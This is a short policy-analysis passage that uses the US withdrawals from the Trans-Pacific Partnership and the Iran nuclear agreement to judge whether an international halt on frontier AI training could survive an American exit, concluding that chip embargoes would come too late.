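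Whether the remaining members of an agreement can carry on after one leaves depends on what they still have to offer one another. In January 2017 the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. The other eleven still gained from trading with one another, and they signed a slightly reduced version in March 2018. In May 2018 the United States also left the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Britain, France and Germany stayed in, but they could not protect companies trading with Iran from American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

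A halt would be closer to the Iran agreement, because American restraint would provide most of the safety. Allies could still refuse to sell the United States new chips and chipmaking machines, which would hurt American companies more each year as their chips wore out. But the United States already has far more chips than one frontier training run needs, so even an embargo imposed the day Washington left would come too late to prevent one.
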